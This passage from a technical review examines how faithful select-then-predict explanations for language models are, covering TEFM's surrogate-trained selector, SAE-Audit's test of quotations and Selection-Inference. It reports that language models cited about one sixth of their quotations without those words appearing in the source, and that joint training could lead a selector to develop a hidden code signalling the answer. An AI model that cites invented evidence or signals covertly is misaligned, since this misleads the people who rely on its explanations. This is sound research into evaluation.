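If the output were the prediction from the selected evidence, the omitted measurements would not enter the final computation. They would still influence the selection, because the program would choose evidence to fit $p_{\text{full}}$, an answer they had already helped to determine.

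### A surrogate for the language model

*TEFM* (Hou, Sha and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model, but with structured records instead of text. For hospital records, the task is to tell whether a patient died during the last admission. A separate network compresses each admission into three code tokens, so the language model reads about 35 tokens per patient instead of about 3,900.

To explain a prediction, a selector picks the fields of the record that matter. Training it against the language model would be slow, and the codes are discrete, so no gradient could pass through them. Hou and colleagues therefore train a *surrogate*, a small network that imitates the language model's predictions, and train the selector against that. With $x$ for the record, $z$ for a soft mask, $E$ for the encoder behind the codes and $g$ for the surrogate, the selector minimises

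$$\lVert E(x \odot z) - E(x)\rVert^2 \;+\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(g(E(x))\,\|\,g(E(x \odot z))\big) \;+\; 0.1\,\lVert z\rVert_1.$$

The first term keeps the encoding of the masked record close to that of the full record, the second keeps the surrogate's prediction the same, and the third keeps the mask small.

This set-up doesn't guarantee that fields left out of the explanation had no effect on the prediction. The language model predicts from codes computed from the complete record, so every field can affect the result. The explanation also depends on the surrogate, so it may omit fields that influence only the language model or include fields that influence only the surrogate.

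Researchers can still measure how well the selected fields work by encoding only those fields and running the language model on the result. Accuracy was 82.1% with the full record, 80.4% with a selected fifth of the fields and 74.7% with a selected twentieth. Random selections of the same sizes gave 65.0% and 54.9%. When Hou and colleagues trained the selector only to preserve the surrogate's predictions, accuracy with a fifth of the fields was 72.9%, which suggests that the surrogate alone is a poor guide for choosing the language model's input. These figures compare predictions with the true outcomes, so they don't measure how often the language model's answer matched the one it gave with the full record.

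A much stricter check compares the codes directly, without the surrogate. If the selected fields alone produce exactly the same codes as the full record, the language model receives the same input, so its prediction can't depend on whether the other fields were there. For records that fail the check, one could report the prediction made from the selected fields. This would make TEFM a genuine select-then-predict model, but would lower its accuracy by about two points when it keeps a fifth of the fields.

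### How faithful are verbatim quotations?

*SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, measures how much quotations matter when a language model can read everything. The models received the registered plan of a clinical trial, estimated the probability that the trial would end early, and had to support their estimate with up to five word-for-word quotations as evidence.

Shen then ran versions of ERASER's comprehensiveness and sufficiency tests on the quoted passages and, as a control, on the same number of random passages of similar length. The last column of the table is for a simple statistical model that bases its estimate on which of 162 clinical concepts appear in the plan and cites the passages where the most important ones occur.

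| Result on 250 trial plans | deepseek-v4-flash | GPT-5.6-terra | Concept model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change after deleting cited passages | 15.2 points | 10.9 points | 13.3 points |
| Change after deleting random passages | 11.0 points | 9.1 points | 5.1 points |
| Change after keeping only cited passages | 22.6 points | 14.0 points | 7.3 points |
| Change after keeping only random passages | 27.5 points | 17.4 points | 15.7 points |
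| Estimate unchanged after deleting cited passages | 37% | 14% | 0% |
| Quotations not found in the plan | 17% | 16% | 0% |

Deleting the language models' quotations changed their estimates only 1.4 and 1.2 times as much as deleting random passages did, compared with 2.6 times for the concept model. About one in six quotations wasn't in the plan, even allowing for small differences in wording, so instructing the models to quote word for word didn't ensure that the evidence existed. A program that copies statements by their labels does ensure this.

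The quotations may be more faithful than these results suggest. The deepseek model gave its estimates in steps of five points, so rounding could hide a small change. If its answers vary between runs, that variation adds to the measured effects of deleting both quotations and random passages, which pulls their ratio toward 1. Neither model was good at the task, with balanced accuracies of 61% and 63%, where guessing gives 50%, so there may have been little evidence to quote. On a second task, estimating how many people a trial would enrol, deleting the quotations had about 1.8 times the effect of deleting random passages for both language models, similar to the result for the concept model.

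When the two language models had to answer from their own quotations alone, their estimates changed by 23 and 14 points on average (third row of the table). Either their original answers depended heavily on text they hadn't quoted, or the quotations were too fragmentary to use alone.

### What the answering model already knows

An answering model that sees only the selected text can still draw on what it learned in pretraining. Suppose the selection call keeps only the words "Casablanca (1942)" from a film review. The answering call may label the review positive because the model has learned that critics admire the film. The dropped text had no direct influence on this label, but the kept words contain nothing about the reviewer's opinion.

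A predictor trained from scratch on reviews could also learn to associate a film's title with good ratings, but a large language model's training text covers far more films, people and events. Creswell and Shanahan reduce the problem by hiding the question from the inference call, so the model can't answer it from what it learned in training. This works for puzzles whose answer is a statement that follows from other statements. It is harder to apply to a request like "Does this contract allow subletting?", where the model needs the question to find the relevant information.

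They tested the effect by giving each science question the context of a different question. Selection-Inference with the halter answered 9.4% correctly, compared with 30.0% for the model that writes a proof and an answer in one call. They conclude that the one-call model relies more on knowledge from pretraining. The difference is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because guessing among four choices, as in the runway question, gives 25%, and 30.0% is barely above that. Selection-Inference can also answer "Unknown" instead of guessing, which lowers its score in this test regardless of what it has learned.

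Anyone running such a pipeline can do a similar test by giving the answering call a selection from an unrelated document. If the call returns the same answer with equal confidence, the displayed text probably wasn't the reason for the answer.

### Can the selection decide the answer?

The selection call receives both the question and the full context, so it can determine the answer before it selects anything. Creswell and colleagues discuss a context that mentions a white lion and a green one. If the question is again what color Greg the lion is, selecting the white lion leads to "white" and selecting the green one leads to "green". The inference call reasons correctly in both cases, with no indication that the other lion exists.

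Creswell and colleagues count this as an advantage, because the user can see which lion the answer came from. This is more useful than an unexplained answer, but the pipeline doesn't explain why it chose one lion over the other, and that choice decided the answer.

Another result suggests that selection did decide answers in practice. Creswell and Shanahan removed the facts from the ProofWriter problems and left only general rules, such as "if something is cold then it is blue", so no valid proof was possible. The pipeline correctly refused to answer in 69.7% of cases, but it still got 29.5% right. If both figures cover the same problems, nearly all the answers it gave were correct. Creswell and Shanahan suggest that the rules alone can reveal the answer. The selection call could, for example, pick a rule whose conclusion matches the question, and the inference call could then state that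 conclusion as if the rule's conditions were met. The displayed steps would look like a proof, although the question had determined the conclusion.

These pipelines avoid one danger of joint training, which is that the answering model could learn that a comma means "positive". Creswell and Shanahan trained each part separately and never rewarded the whole pipeline for correct answers, and prompted models get no training on the task at all. But a selection can still reveal the label without such a code, as Llama 3's selections did in the reviews about the day and the movie.

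An answering model can also draw conclusions from what the selector chose, even if the two were never trained together. A prompt that introduces a passage as "the relevant evidence" implies that somebody judged it relevant. If the task is to decide whether a document supports a claim, an empty selection suggests the answer "no", so the selector can produce that answer by selecting nothing. Training the selector and answering model together with a reward for correct answers would probably improve accuracy, but it would also bring back the incentive to develop a code for signaling the answer.
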